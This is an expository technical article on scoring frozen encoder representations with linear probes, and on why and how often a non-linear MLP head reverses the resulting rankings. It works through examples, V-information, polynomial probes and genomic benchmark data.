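# Ranking learned representations with linear probes, and how a non-linear head can reverse the order

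## How a frozen representation is scored and ranked

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph, a recording or a stretch of DNA, into a list of numbers. The list is the input's representation, and each number is a feature. Many encoders learn from unlabelled data through self-supervised learning, in which the network trains on an invented task, such as filling in hidden parts of an image, and forms features that are also useful for other tasks. Researchers can't test an encoder on every task it might later be used for, so they score it on a substitute task.

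Researchers most commonly score a frozen representation with a linear probe. They freeze the encoder (hold its weights fixed) and train a linear classifier on its outputs, using labelled examples. The classifier's accuracy on new examples becomes the encoder's score, and sorting encoders by score gives a ranking. That ranking can depend on the classifier. Replacing the linear classifier with a small non-linear network often raises accuracy, but by different amounts for different encoders, so the encoder in second place may move to first.

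Researchers also routinely use this procedure on data other than ordinary photographs. *Morphology classification for galaxies in the Kilo Degree Survey* (2026) applies it to telescope images and calls the accuracy a "direct proxy" for feature quality. In *GENEB*, Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026) rank 40 genomic models on 100 tasks with logistic regression, the statistical term for a linear probe.

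### From pixels to class scores

A program shrinks a photograph of a lion until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crops the central 224 by 224 square. With three colour values per pixel, the square contains 150,528 numbers. The encoder, a widely used image network called ResNet-50, turns these numbers into 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 positions and averages each map to produce a vector *h* of 2,048 features. Once the encoder's weights are fixed, *h* is the photograph's frozen representation.

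Averaging the maps is a form of pooling, which turns many vectors into one. Vision transformers, the other common family of image encoders, allow more ways to pool. They cut the image into patches, usually 196, and produce a vector for each patch plus one for a "class token" that gathers information from the whole image. An evaluator can use the class token's vector, average the patch vectors, or train an attentive probe, which learns how much weight to give each patch.

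The head is the small model that goes from *h* to a prediction. A linear probe computes

p = softmax(W h + b)

where W holds one row of weights per class and b one constant per class. Each class score is a weighted sum of the features. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the outputs are positive and sum to one. Suppose that *h* had only three features, with values 2, 0 and 1, that the weights for "lion" were 1, −1 and 0.5 and those for "house cat" 0.5, 1 and 0, and that both constants were zero. The lion scores 2.5, the cat scores 1, and the softmax gives the lion a probability of 82%.

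Most classification networks already end in a linear layer. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) write the network as f(x) = Wφ(x), where φ is the encoder, and replace W with a newly trained linear probe. If the probe is more accurate than W, the last layer is at fault and the features are better than the network's accuracy suggests.

An MLP head (for multi-layer perceptron) puts one or more hidden layers in between. With a single hidden layer it computes

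p = softmax(W₂ σ(W₁ h + b₁) + b₂)

where σ replaces every negative number with zero, an operation called ReLU. Everything depends on σ, because without it the two matrices would multiply out into one and the head would be linear again. In a linear probe, raising the third feature by one always changes the lion's score by the same amount. A hidden unit that computes max(0, h₁ + h₃ − 2) behaves differently: raising h₃ from 0 to 1 has no effect on it when h₁ is 1, and lifts its output by one when h₁ is 2. The head can therefore use combinations of features.

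It need not be larger. For 2,048 features and 1,000 classes a linear probe has about 2.05 million adjustable numbers, while an MLP head with 256 hidden units, the width that Ledneva and colleagues use, has about 0.78 million. (The same kind of small network also turns up during pretraining. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, attach one to their encoder SimCLR as a "projection head" and throw it away afterwards. It plays no part in the scoring.)

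### The standard procedure and its alternatives

A linear evaluation runs as follows.

1. Choose a labelled dataset and set part of it aside for testing.
2. Run the images through the frozen encoder and collect the vectors.
3. In many recipes, standardise each feature: subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation.
4. Train the head on the training vectors by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct class falls. No adjustment passes back into the encoder.
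5. Count how often the highest-scoring class is the right one on the test images.
6. Do the same for every other encoder, and sort.

The details vary between research groups. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) trains the head for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and standardises the features so that one learning rate suits every model. Ledneva and colleagues average over five random seeds and report the Matthews correlation coefficient instead of accuracy because it is more reliable when some classes are much rarer than others.

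K-nearest-neighbour (kNN) scoring requires no further training. The evaluator stores the vector of every training image, then classifies each test image by a vote among the labels of the *k* stored vectors that point in the most similar direction. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced the encoder DINO, gives closer neighbours a heavier vote and finds that *k* = 20 works best in most runs. Unlike a linear probe, a kNN classifier can follow a curved boundary between classes, but it cannot ignore a useless feature, which a linear probe can do by setting that feature's weight to zero.

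In fine-tuning, the evaluator attaches a new linear layer and trains it together with the encoder's weights. Because this training changes the representation, the score describes the encoder as a starting point. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) ranks fine-tuning as the method that needs by far the most compute. A variant that needs less fine-tunes on only 1% or 10% of the labels.

The score a paper reports depends partly on the kind of encoder it presents. According to the survey *Know Your Self-supervised Learning* (2023), researchers mostly prefer linear evaluation for discriminative encoders, which learn to tell images apart, and fine-tuning for generative encoders, which learn to reconstruct missing parts. Some papers report several scores. For example, *Physics-Aware Self-Supervised Pretraining on Multi-Domain Raman Spectra* (2026) reports linear, attentive and fine-tuned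 results for the same encoder.

### Where the linear probe came from

The practice is slightly older than the name. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces its use in language research to two 2015 papers in which classifiers were trained on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The usual reference for ranking image encoders is Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016), *Colorful Image Colorization*. They froze a network that had learned to colour black-and-white photographs, trained linear classifiers on each of its convolutional layers to recognise objects, and compared the results with those of rival self-supervised networks. They used a network with random weights as a baseline and one trained on the labels as a ceiling.

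Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the term "probe" later that year in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They used probes to compare the layers of a single network, and likened them to thermometers placed at many points. In a ResNet-50, probe error fell almost steadily, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. The comparison is a little uneven because the probes read channel averages, and the last block has eight times as many channels as the first. Still, a later layer computes only from an earlier layer's output, so it cannot hold more information about the label. Depth improves the form of that information. Alain and Bengio kept their probes linear because training a linear probe is a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. They considered multi-layer probes but judged them premature because they would lose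 this property.

In 2020, Chen and colleagues described linear evaluation as widely used and its accuracy as a proxy for representation quality. It was popular in large part because it saves computation. Training a head takes many passes over the data, and Alain and Bengio's setup could process about 100 images a second through the encoder, compared with 6,000 a second once the features were stored on disk. This saving disappears if the recipe crops and flips the training images at random, as DINO's does, because the encoder must then process every altered copy. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the image-and-text model CLIP, compares 66 models on 27 datasets. It uses linear classifiers partly because fine-tuning would have added far more settings to tune for each of the 1,782 evaluations.

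Another reason to use a linear classifier instead of fine-tuning is that fine-tuning adapts the representation to each dataset, which can hide a failure of pretraining. A linear classifier is not flexible enough to compensate for such a failure, but an MLP head might be. MLP heads also need more care to train. In an experiment that the *Cookbook* reproduces, an MLP head on SimCLR features needed only a few epochs and then began to overfit, while a linear head never did.

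Linear probe results can depend heavily on training settings, despite the claim that there are few to worry about. The DINO paper reports that linear accuracy varies widely with the learning rate. *Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025) reports that DINO's linear recipe, applied to new encoders, gave results well below what their kNN scores had suggested. It notes that other groups search from 30 to over 100 combinations of settings per evaluation, and recommends kNN instead. Settings can matter even though the training loss is convex. Convexity guarantees that any local minimum is a global one, but a run of fixed length may stop before reaching it, and the lowest training loss need not give the best accuracy on new images.

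### Comparing two rankings

Suppose that an evaluator scores four encoders with two heads. The numbers here are invented.

| Encoder | Linear probe (%) | Rank | MLP head (%) | Rank | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 1 | 77 | 2 | +1 |
| B | 74 | 2 | 79 | 1 | +5 |
| C | 71 | 3 | 74 | 4 | +3 |
| D | 65 | 4 | 76 | 3 | +11 |

The gain is the score under the non-linear head minus the score under the linear probe. Every encoder gains, and the order changes anyway.

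Two encoders form a reversed pair if one head puts the first ahead and the other head puts the second ahead. Four encoders make six pairs. A and B have changed places, and so have C and D, so the share of reversed pairs is two in six, or 33%. The Spearman correlation looks at how far each encoder has moved. With *d* for the difference between an encoder's two ranks, *n* for the number of encoders and no ties, it equals

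ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Each encoder in the table has moved one place, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation. If the MLP head had produced the order B, C, A, D, two pairs would still be reversed, but ρ would be 0.4 because A would have dropped two places and squaring gives larger moves more weight.

Both measures ignore the size of the gaps between scores, so a pair of encoders that differs by a tenth of a point counts as much as a pair that differs by ten points, although the order of the closer pair may flip by chance. A few very weak encoders at the bottom of a list will also keep ρ high almost regardless of how the top encoders are ordered, and the top encoders are usually the ones that matter.

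The details of an evaluation can change how encoders rank. The DINO paper lists linear and kNN accuracy for nine self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders. OBoW beats InfoMin under the linear probe (73.8% to 73.0%) but loses under kNN (61.9% to 65.3%). Of the 34 pairs without a tie, 6 are reversed in this way. But the linear scores of the rival methods appear to come from earlier publications, each with its own recipe, so the reversals may not be due to the head alone. Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) ran 26 models through the same settings with normalised features in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.99 between linear and kNN scores.

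### Three meanings of "reliable"

Calling a linear ranking reliable may mean that the order stays the same with a different head. This is the easiest claim to check because it only requires training a second head on the same frozen vectors and labels. Belinkov mentions a few language studies in which more complex probes scored higher and the relative order stayed much the same, but calls the evidence somewhat anecdotal and adds that the pattern can reverse under other measures.

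Or they may mean that the order predicts how the encoders will perform in later use. An order that holds under every head could still fail to predict this, because later use may involve other data or an encoder that is no longer frozen. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) reports that, with 1,000 labelled images per task, a network trained to tell real pictures from generated ones reached 43.3% under linear evaluation, ahead of two self-supervised encoders. After fine-tuning, both clearly beat it. The linear result is therefore a poor guide for anyone who plans to fine-tune, though it is still useful to someone who will keep the encoder frozen and put a linear classifier on top.

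The most ambitious interpretation of the score is that it reflects what the representation contains. Belinkov observes that authors often refer to the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of information without defining these terms, which mean different things. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a lion on the savannah, shown as a picture and as a page of raw computer code. The code holds more information, but only the picture would help a person react in time. A linear probe detects information that is linearly accessible, meaning that a weighted sum can extract it. A high score on new images shows that the representation carries information about the labels, but a low score shows only that the probe found no such weighted sum. A high score also doesn't prove that training put the information there. On images of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio saw the probe's error fall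 from 8% to 2% across the layers of an untrained network.

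## Why a non-linear head can reverse the order: the mathematics and a worked example

Suppose encoder A scores higher than encoder B under a linear probe. Switching to a non-linear head reverses the order exactly when B's gain from the switch exceeds A's gain by more than A's original lead.

To see this, write L for an encoder's linear score and G for its gain. Under the non-linear head the two encoders score L_A + G_A and L_B + G_B, so B comes out ahead when

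L_B + G_B > L_A + G_A, or equivalently G_B − G_A > L_A − L_B.

In the previous section's invented table, A led B by 2 points and B gained 4 points more than A, so B overtook A. D gained 10 points more than A, but A stayed ahead because it had led D by 11.

Whether the order changes depends on how widely the gains vary compared with the linear scores. The average gain does not matter, because if every encoder gained ten points, the order would stay the same. If all the gains in a group of encoders lie within three points of each other, two encoders whose linear scores differ by more than three points cannot change places, but two that differ by half a point easily can.

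That leaves the question of why one encoder should gain more than another. A very small example is enough to answer it.

### Two encoders that change places

A and B now stand for two new encoders. The label y is +1 or −1, equally often. A's representation is a single number, also +1 or −1, that equals the label 80% of the time. B's representation is two independent numbers, u and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The label equals their product uv 95% of the time, so it is usually +1 when the two signs match and −1 when they differ.

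Representation A's best score is 80%, whether the head is linear or non-linear. A head that reads one two-valued number can only copy it, reverse it, or always give the same answer. Those rules are right 80%, 20% and 50% of the time, and extra hidden layers don't create any others, so A's gain is zero.

B has four equally likely sign combinations. The last two columns below give the scores of a linear rule and a non-linear rule. Each rule predicts +1 when its score is positive and −1 when it is negative.

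| u | v | Usual label | u + v − 1 | Absolute value of u + v, minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −3 | +1 |

No linear rule gets all four rows right. A linear rule gives each row the score s = w₁u + w₂v + b. The scores of the first and last rows add up to 2b, because the weights cancel, and so do the scores of the two middle rows. A perfect rule would need the first sum to be positive and the second to be negative, but the sums are equal. The rule u + v − 1 gets three of the four rows right, so its accuracy is ¾ × 95% + ¼ × 5% = 72.5%.

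Logistic regression, which evaluators usually use to fit a linear probe, does even worse and falls to chance. The data have the same distribution if we reverse the signs of u and y together, of v and y, or of u and v. So for any setting (w₁, w₂, b), the settings (−w₁, −w₂, b), (w₁, −w₂, −b) and (−w₁, w₂, −b) have the same loss. The average of the four is (0, 0, 0), and because cross-entropy is convex, the loss there can't be higher than the loss at the four settings. Setting all three parameters to zero therefore minimizes the loss, and it gives each class a probability of 50% on every input. On a finite sample, the weights come out small instead of zero and their signs vary with the sample, so the resulting rule gets one, two or three combinations right, for an accuracy of 27.5%, 50% or 72.5%.

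Logistic regression does not choose the rule that is right 72.5% of the time. Cross-entropy penalises confident errors heavily, and that rule is most confident where it is usually wrong: its one wrong score is −3, while its correct scores all have size 1. Every linear rule that gets three combinations right has this flaw, because the two sums above are equal and so the wrong score must be as large as the other three put together.

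Lee and Kondor (2026) ran a version of this task without label noise in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. They mixed two signs into 64 features and tested whether probes could tell if the signs matched. A linear probe scored 50.1%, and a probe that could also use squares and products of features scored 100%.

An MLP head with two ReLU units also solves the problem. One unit computes max(0, u + v) and the other max(0, −u − v). Their sum is the absolute value of u + v, which is 2 when the signs match and 0 when they differ. Subtracting 1 gives uv exactly, and the head scores 95%. No head can do better, because the remaining 5% is random. A single hidden unit would not be enough, because its output can only rise, or only fall, as its weighted sum grows. A cut-off on the output is therefore no better than a cut-off on the sum, which is a linear rule.

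With the best linear rule, A leads B by 7.5 points. Switching to the non-linear head raises B's score by 22.5 points and leaves A's unchanged, so B finishes 15 points ahead. With logistic regression, A leads by 30 points and B gains 45 from the switch, so B still finishes 15 points ahead.

### Changing the coordinates

Appending the product to B gives the representation (u, v, uv). A linear probe can now score 95% by putting all its weight on the third feature. The two versions of B carry the same information, since uv can be computed from u and v, yet the linear ranking puts A above the original B and below the extended one.

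Wide networks can produce such features without learning them. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, derive from earlier theory that a weighted sum of enough random non-linear features can approximate almost any sufficiently smooth target as closely as desired. To test how many features are enough, they ran a simulation in which a fixed random map scrambled two hidden numbers and a small network with random weights turned the result into features. With about 100 features, a linear readout recovered the two numbers almost perfectly. This fits Alain and Bengio's result for their untrained digit network, where probe error dropped most at the first ReLU.

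The simulation also shows that a high linear score reveals little about how the features are arranged. Kutluozen and colleagues predicted in the opposite direction, from the two hidden numbers to the features. The hidden numbers linearly accounted for 99% of the variation in the features in a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights, 78% in one trained without the penalty, and about 20% in the random network. Yet at the width where they made this comparison, a linear readout recovered the hidden numbers essentially perfectly from all three networks.

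Some changes to a representation make no difference to a linear probe. Suppose that h′ = Mh + t, where M is an invertible matrix and t is a constant vector. This covers rotating the features, stretching them, mixing them and shifting them. A probe with weights W and constants b on the old features has an exact counterpart on the new ones, with weights WM⁻¹ and constants b − WM⁻¹t, because

WM⁻¹h′ + (b − WM⁻¹t) = Wh + b.

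Every set of class scores that was available before the change is still available, so the best linear score is the same. This is also true of an MLP head of any given width, since its first layer is a weighted sum plus a constant and can compensate for the change. Changes of this kind, called affine, therefore can't reverse the order of a pair under either head, provided that the evaluator finds the best weights. Regularisation and early stopping can break this guarantee, as discussed in a later section. The guarantee also doesn't cover kNN scoring, because stretching one feature can change which stored vectors are nearest.

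Other one-to-one changes can affect the best linear score. Replacing B's second feature with the product gives the representation (u, uv). This loses no information, because multiplying the two features gives v back, but the best linear score rises from 72.5% to 95%. An MLP head can undo such a change if it has enough hidden units, and an unlimited head can always undo it.

### What an unlimited head would measure

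The most powerful head would give many encoders the same score, even though it might seem the fairest choice because it would give every encoder full credit for the information it contains.

The reason is the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If an encoder computes its representation h from an input x, then

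I(h; Y) ≤ I(x; Y).

Processing an input x into a representation h can lose information about the label but can never add any. The best possible head on h also can't be more accurate than the best possible head on x, because any rule that classifies from h can be applied to x by first computing h. If the encoder has lost no information about the label, the two heads are equally accurate.

With an unlimited head, all encoders that lose no information therefore tie with each other and with the raw pixels. Encoders rank differently only because of the information they discard. In the example, all three versions of B score 95% with this head, and A scores 80% because it carries less information about the label.

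Alain and Bengio's work on probes began with this inequality. They saw probe error fall across the layers of ResNet-50, from 99% on the raw pixels, and the inequality means that this fall can't come from added information.

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, showed on handwritten digits that encoders that lose no information can still score differently under a linear probe. Their encoders received the top half of each digit and were built so that the input could be recovered from the output whatever the weights. On the pixels of the top half, a linear classifier reached about 85% accuracy and a small non-linear network about 94%. Linear accuracy rose above the pixel baseline as they trained an encoder with a standard self-supervised objective, and fell below it when they trained an encoder of the same design to make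 linear classification as hard as possible. An unlimited head would have reached the same accuracy on all of these encoders. As a thought experiment, they add that a linear classifier would probably do worse on the compressed bits of a lossless image format such as PNG than on the pixels.

A more expressive head can still be better for finding out whether the information is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes this point and describes research in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. For ranking encoders, however, both extremes have drawbacks, because a linear probe's score leaves out B's product and an unlimited head's score doesn't reflect how easy an encoder has made its information to use.

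### Measuring what a given head can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that covers the whole range between these extremes. They call it V-information, where V is the set of heads that the evaluator allows. For a representation X and a label Y,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[−log f[x](y)]

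Here f[x](y) is the probability that the head f assigns to the correct label y given x. The second line is the lowest average cross-entropy that heads in V can reach, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest they can reach without the representation. V-information is how much access to the representation lowers this minimum. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

Xu and colleagues require that a head can always ignore its input, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible head, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed noise level, V-information equals R², the share of variance explained, multiplied by the variance of the target. An evaluator who trains a linear probe already has most of what they need to estimate V-information, because the probe's average cross-entropy on new examples estimates H_V(Y | X).

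For the two encoders the calculation is short. Without any input, the best forecast is 50% for each label, which costs 1 bit per example. With A, the best forecast gives the indicated label 80%, and the average cost is

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits.

A therefore provides 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. A linear probe can make this forecast, so a more powerful head adds nothing.

With B, logistic regression does best by setting every weight to zero, which again gives a loss of 1 bit, so B's linear V-information is exactly zero. Using the rule u + v − 1 directly as the input to logistic regression's probability formula would give a loss of 1.44 bits, which is worse than using no input. The MLP head can assign a probability of 95% to the sign of uv, which gives a loss of 0.286 bits, so B provides it with 0.714 bits of V-information.

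| Representation | Best linear rule | MLP head | Linear V-information (bits) | MLP V-information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| B: (u, v) | 72.5% | 95% | 0 | 0.714 |
| (u, v, uv) | 95% | 95% | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| (u, uv) | 95% | 95% | 0.714 | 0.714 |

Appending uv raises linear V-information from zero to 0.714 bits, so processing can increase V-information. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption. Given unlimited computation, an encrypted message and its plain text carry the same mutual information with any label, but a reader with ordinary abilities can use only the plain text. B is a small cipher in which uv is the plain text, u is the encrypted message and v is the key. Neither u nor v alone gives any information about the label.

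Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues there is no violation, because a feature map only makes existing information more usable and creates no new information. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality always holds for mutual information but can fail for V-information with a restricted V, which is a different quantity.

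Which encoder carries more usable information about the label therefore depends on the choice of V. Encoder A carries more if V is the set of linear probes, and encoder B carries more if V includes small MLPs.

Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, use V-information to show that the best encoder depends on the head. They prove that a representation allows the lowest possible loss for heads in V exactly when it maximises V-information for that same V. To test this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they trained encoders together with MLP heads of different widths, froze the encoders, and trained new heads of different widths on each one. A new head generally did best on the encoder whose original head had the same width, so changing only the head changed the order of the encoders. The worst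 results came when the new head was much narrower than the original, for example one hidden unit on an encoder trained with 16. They trained and scored the new heads on the same images, so these results show the best achievable fit, not the error on new data.

### Linear probes as the first step of a polynomial hierarchy

If a linear head is too restrictive and an unlimited one is too permissive, an evaluator needs a principle for choosing a head in between. Lee and Kondor derive such a principle from the coordinates of a representation.

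Lee and Kondor begin with two networks that have linear output layers and give identical scores on every input. If each network's final hidden vectors and output weights span all the available dimensions, an invertible matrix must turn one network's hidden vectors into the other's. If the output layers also have constants, the vectors may differ by a shift as well. Nothing in the networks' behaviour makes one set of coordinates more correct than the other, so Lee and Kondor conclude that a family of probes should be able to compute the same scores in both.

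To keep the probes simple, they also require the scores to form a finite-dimensional linear space, which means that each score is a weighted sum of functions from a fixed, finite list. They prove that, apart from the family containing only zero, the only families of continuous scores that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some degree. Degree 0 gives constants, and degree 1 gives linear probes, which are weighted sums of the features plus a constant. Degree 2 adds all squares and products of two features, degree 3 adds products of three, and so on.

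MLP heads are not on this ladder. They pass the coordinate test, but the sum of two heads with 256 hidden units each generally needs 512, so heads of a fixed width do not form a linear space. Allowing every width would give a linear space, but an infinite-dimensional one. A quadratic probe is therefore a different kind of non-linear head from the usual MLP, although both solve the two-sign problem.

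The theorem also rules out keeping only a few selected products. Rewriting B in terms of p = u + v and q = u − v turns the single product uv into (p² − q²)/4, so a list that contained the right term in the old coordinates may lack the right terms in the new ones. Lee and Kondor saw this on an artificial regression task when they chose 50 terms in one set of coordinates and kept the same list after a random change of coordinates. The predictions became far worse than guessing the average, while a full quadratic probe gave the same scores as before, up to rounding error.

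Their parity experiments show that each increase in polynomial degree can be necessary. They used seven tasks with points on a circle, one for each degree N from 2 to 8. On each task, polynomials of degree N − 1 stayed at chance, while polynomials of degree N scored at least 98.5%.

Subject-verb agreement in English is a natural version of the two-sign example. A subject and verb agree if both are singular or both are plural, so agreement depends on the product of two number features. Lee and Kondor trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties on the Pythia family of language models. They applied all 30 probes to both the subject and the verb, then trained a second head on the resulting 60 scores. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen agreeing pair receives a higher score than a randomly chosen non-agreeing pair (0.5 is chance).

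| Model | Linear head | Full quadratic head | Restricted quadratic head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The restricted head multiplies two weighted sums and adds a linear part. This is enough for the two-sign problem, and it is much less prone to overfitting than the full quadratic head, which fitted its training data almost perfectly. The linear head did better than chance here, presumably because real subjects and verbs do not take the two signs at random with equal probability.

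A quadratic probe did not help in classifying single words as singular or plural. On Pythia-70m, a linear probe reached 91.9% and a full quadratic one 91.7%. The gain depends on the label as well as the encoder, and the same model can gain nothing on one task and 17 points on another. The quadratic probe also took 44 minutes to train, compared with 38 seconds for the linear probe, because 512 features give it 131,841 coefficients.

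The exact symmetry in Lee and Kondor's argument applies to the last layer, and they note that earlier layers may have different or only approximate symmetries. Their theorem shows why a linear probe is a principled choice, but it does not determine which degree to use, so it gives no reason to prefer a linear probe to a degree-2 probe when the two produce different orders.

### The best representation for each head

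One can also fix the kind of head and work out the ideal encoder for it. Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) do this in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations* for self-supervised image encoders, which often learn from altered copies of the same image. They group inputs that should count as equivalent, such as all crops and recolourings of one picture, and consider every task in which all inputs in a group share a label. An ideal encoder lets the chosen kind of head solve all these tasks perfectly and makes the head as reliable as possible when it learns from few examples.

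For linear probes they prove that an encoder is ideal if and only if it meets three conditions:

- a linear probe can tell which group an input belongs to
- all inputs in a group have the same representation
- with K groups, the representations span at least K − 1 dimensions.

The third condition explains what is wrong with B. If we treat the four sign combinations as four groups and ignore the label noise, B has two dimensions but needs three. There are 16 ways to divide four groups between two labels, and a linear probe on (u, v) can solve 14 of them, all except the product uv and its opposite. Changing the representation to (u, uv) solves those two, but the probe then fails on a label that depends on v alone, because v is the product of the two new features. With (u, v, uv), a linear probe can solve all 16. The four points are then the corners of a regular tetrahedron, all equally far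 apart. Dubois and colleagues show that this type of arrangement is ideal when the groups are equally common and the vectors have the same length.

An MLP head must still be able to identify the group, but it may do so non-linearly, and a more complex head generally needs fewer dimensions. An unlimited head needs only one dimension. For example, B's four combinations could sit at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, and the head could assign any label to each. A linear probe on this encoder would do badly on many of the tasks.

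Having many features should therefore help an encoder more in a linear ranking than in an MLP ranking. Dubois and colleagues found this on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Increasing the representation from 512 to 2,048 features raised linear accuracy by about two points, but the gain was smaller when they used MLP heads for both training and evaluation. On the full ImageNet, their variant of SimCLR reached 67.7%, compared with 65.1% for the original, and they attribute most of the difference to having 8,192 features instead of 2,048.

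How an encoder is trained also affects how much it can gain from a non-linear head. SimCLR compares two altered copies of an image after passing them through its non-linear projection head, so its training doesn't directly require the representation beneath the head to be linearly accessible. Dubois and colleagues removed the projection head from one of the two copies, so that training used the representation the way a linear probe later does. Linear-probe accuracy on TinyImageNet rose from 44.9% to 45.8%.

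They then prepared an encoder for an MLP head by including a head of the same shape in its pretraining. It reached 47.5% under an MLP head. An encoder prepared for a linear probe scored 45.9% under a linear probe and only half a point more, 46.4%, under an MLP head. These results confirm that matching the pretraining to the head helps. They don't show whether the order of the two encoders reverses under a linear probe, because the first encoder has no linear score. The theory can't settle this either, since it describes only perfect encoders.

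## How often the order changes when only the head changes

A non-linear head can reverse the order of two encoders, but how often this happens with real ones can't be derived mathematically. To measure it, an evaluator has to keep the frozen representation, labels and test data the same, change only the head, and publish both scores for every encoder. Few studies do all of this. In those that come close, the share of reversed pairs ranges from zero to 60%.

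### Eleven genomic models

The clearest comparison comes from Ledneva and colleagues, who tested whether their ranking of 40 genomic models depended on using logistic regression. They took 11 of the models and one task from each of their 13 task categories, and trained a second head with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units, keeping the features, normalisation, data splits and random seeds the same. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients (1 is perfect, 0 is guessing), averaged over the 13 tasks.

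| Model | Linear probe | MLP head | Gain | Rank, linear → MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator-3B | 0.605 | 0.609 | +0.004 | 1 → 1 |
| Generator-1.2B | 0.579 | 0.595 | +0.016 | 2 → 3 |
| LucaOne | 0.573 | 0.600 | +0.027 | 3 → 2 |
| GenomeOcean-4B | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.000 | 4 → 4 |
| Omni-DNA-1B | 0.550 | 0.542 | −0.009 | 5 → 5 |
| GenomeOcean-500M | 0.536 | 0.535 | −0.001 | 6 → 6= |
| GENA-LM-Large | 0.530 | 0.535 | +0.005 | 7 → 6= |
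| MutBERT | 0.516 | 0.517 | +0.001 | 8 → 9 |
| NT-v2-50M | 0.511 | 0.521 | +0.010 | 9 → 8 |
| GROVER | 0.466 | 0.477 | +0.011 | 10 → 11 |
| HyenaDNA | 0.427 | 0.479 | +0.052 | 11 → 10 |

The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.973, and the mean gain is only 0.011. The same five models lead under both heads, but LucaOne overtakes Generator-1.2B for second place. Lower down, NT-v2-50M overtakes MutBERT and HyenaDNA overtakes GROVER. In total, three of the 55 pairs (5%) reverse, and a fourth ties. Ledneva and colleagues write that the top five positions are identical under both heads and that HyenaDNA keeps its rank, but their scores contradict both claims.

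The published correlation matches this count. Three swaps between neighbours move six models by one place each, so Σd² = 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/1320 = 0.973, compared with 1 for an unchanged order.

In each swap, the trailing encoder gained more from the change of head than the encoder it overtook. LucaOne trailed by 0.006 and gained 0.011 more, NT-v2-50M trailed by 0.005 and gained 0.009 more, and HyenaDNA trailed by 0.039, a large gap on this list, and gained 0.041 more. The new leads are 0.005, 0.004 and 0.002. The averages have no error bars, so a repeat of the experiment might reverse any of these swaps.

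Ledneva and colleagues conclude that the linear ranking is a reliable proxy for the MLP ranking, which is fair for these 11 averages. The standard deviation is about 0.05 for the linear scores and about 0.017 for the gains, so most leads are too large for a difference in gains to overturn.

Whether the conclusion extends to all 40 models is less clear. Ten of the 11 models checked are Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The exception, HyenaDNA, uses long convolutions and gained almost twice as much as any other model. The check includes none of the benchmark's six models built wholly or partly on Mamba, a third architecture. If they gain as much as HyenaDNA did, they could pass several Transformers. The scores of the 40 models are also closer together than those of the 11, which were chosen to cover a wide range, so a small difference in gains could reverse more pairs.

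### Single tasks and averages

The two heads agree much less on individual tasks. Ledneva and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation separately for each of the 13 tasks:

| Task | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Coding or non-coding DNA | 0.982 |
| Phage fragments | 0.982 |
| Long non-coding RNA in maize | 0.973 |
| Virus species | 0.945 |
| Histone mark H3K4me1 | 0.891 |
| Mouse enhancers | 0.891 |
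| Human enhancers | 0.855 |
| Splice sites | 0.818 |
| Transcription factor binding | 0.809 |
| Chromatin accessibility | 0.743 |
| DNA methylation in *E. coli* | 0.673 |
| Promoters in a human cell line | 0.391 |
| Human regulatory regions | −0.082 |

The median correlation is 0.855. With 11 models, this usually means that about one in six pairs has changed order, roughly three times the share in the averaged ranking.

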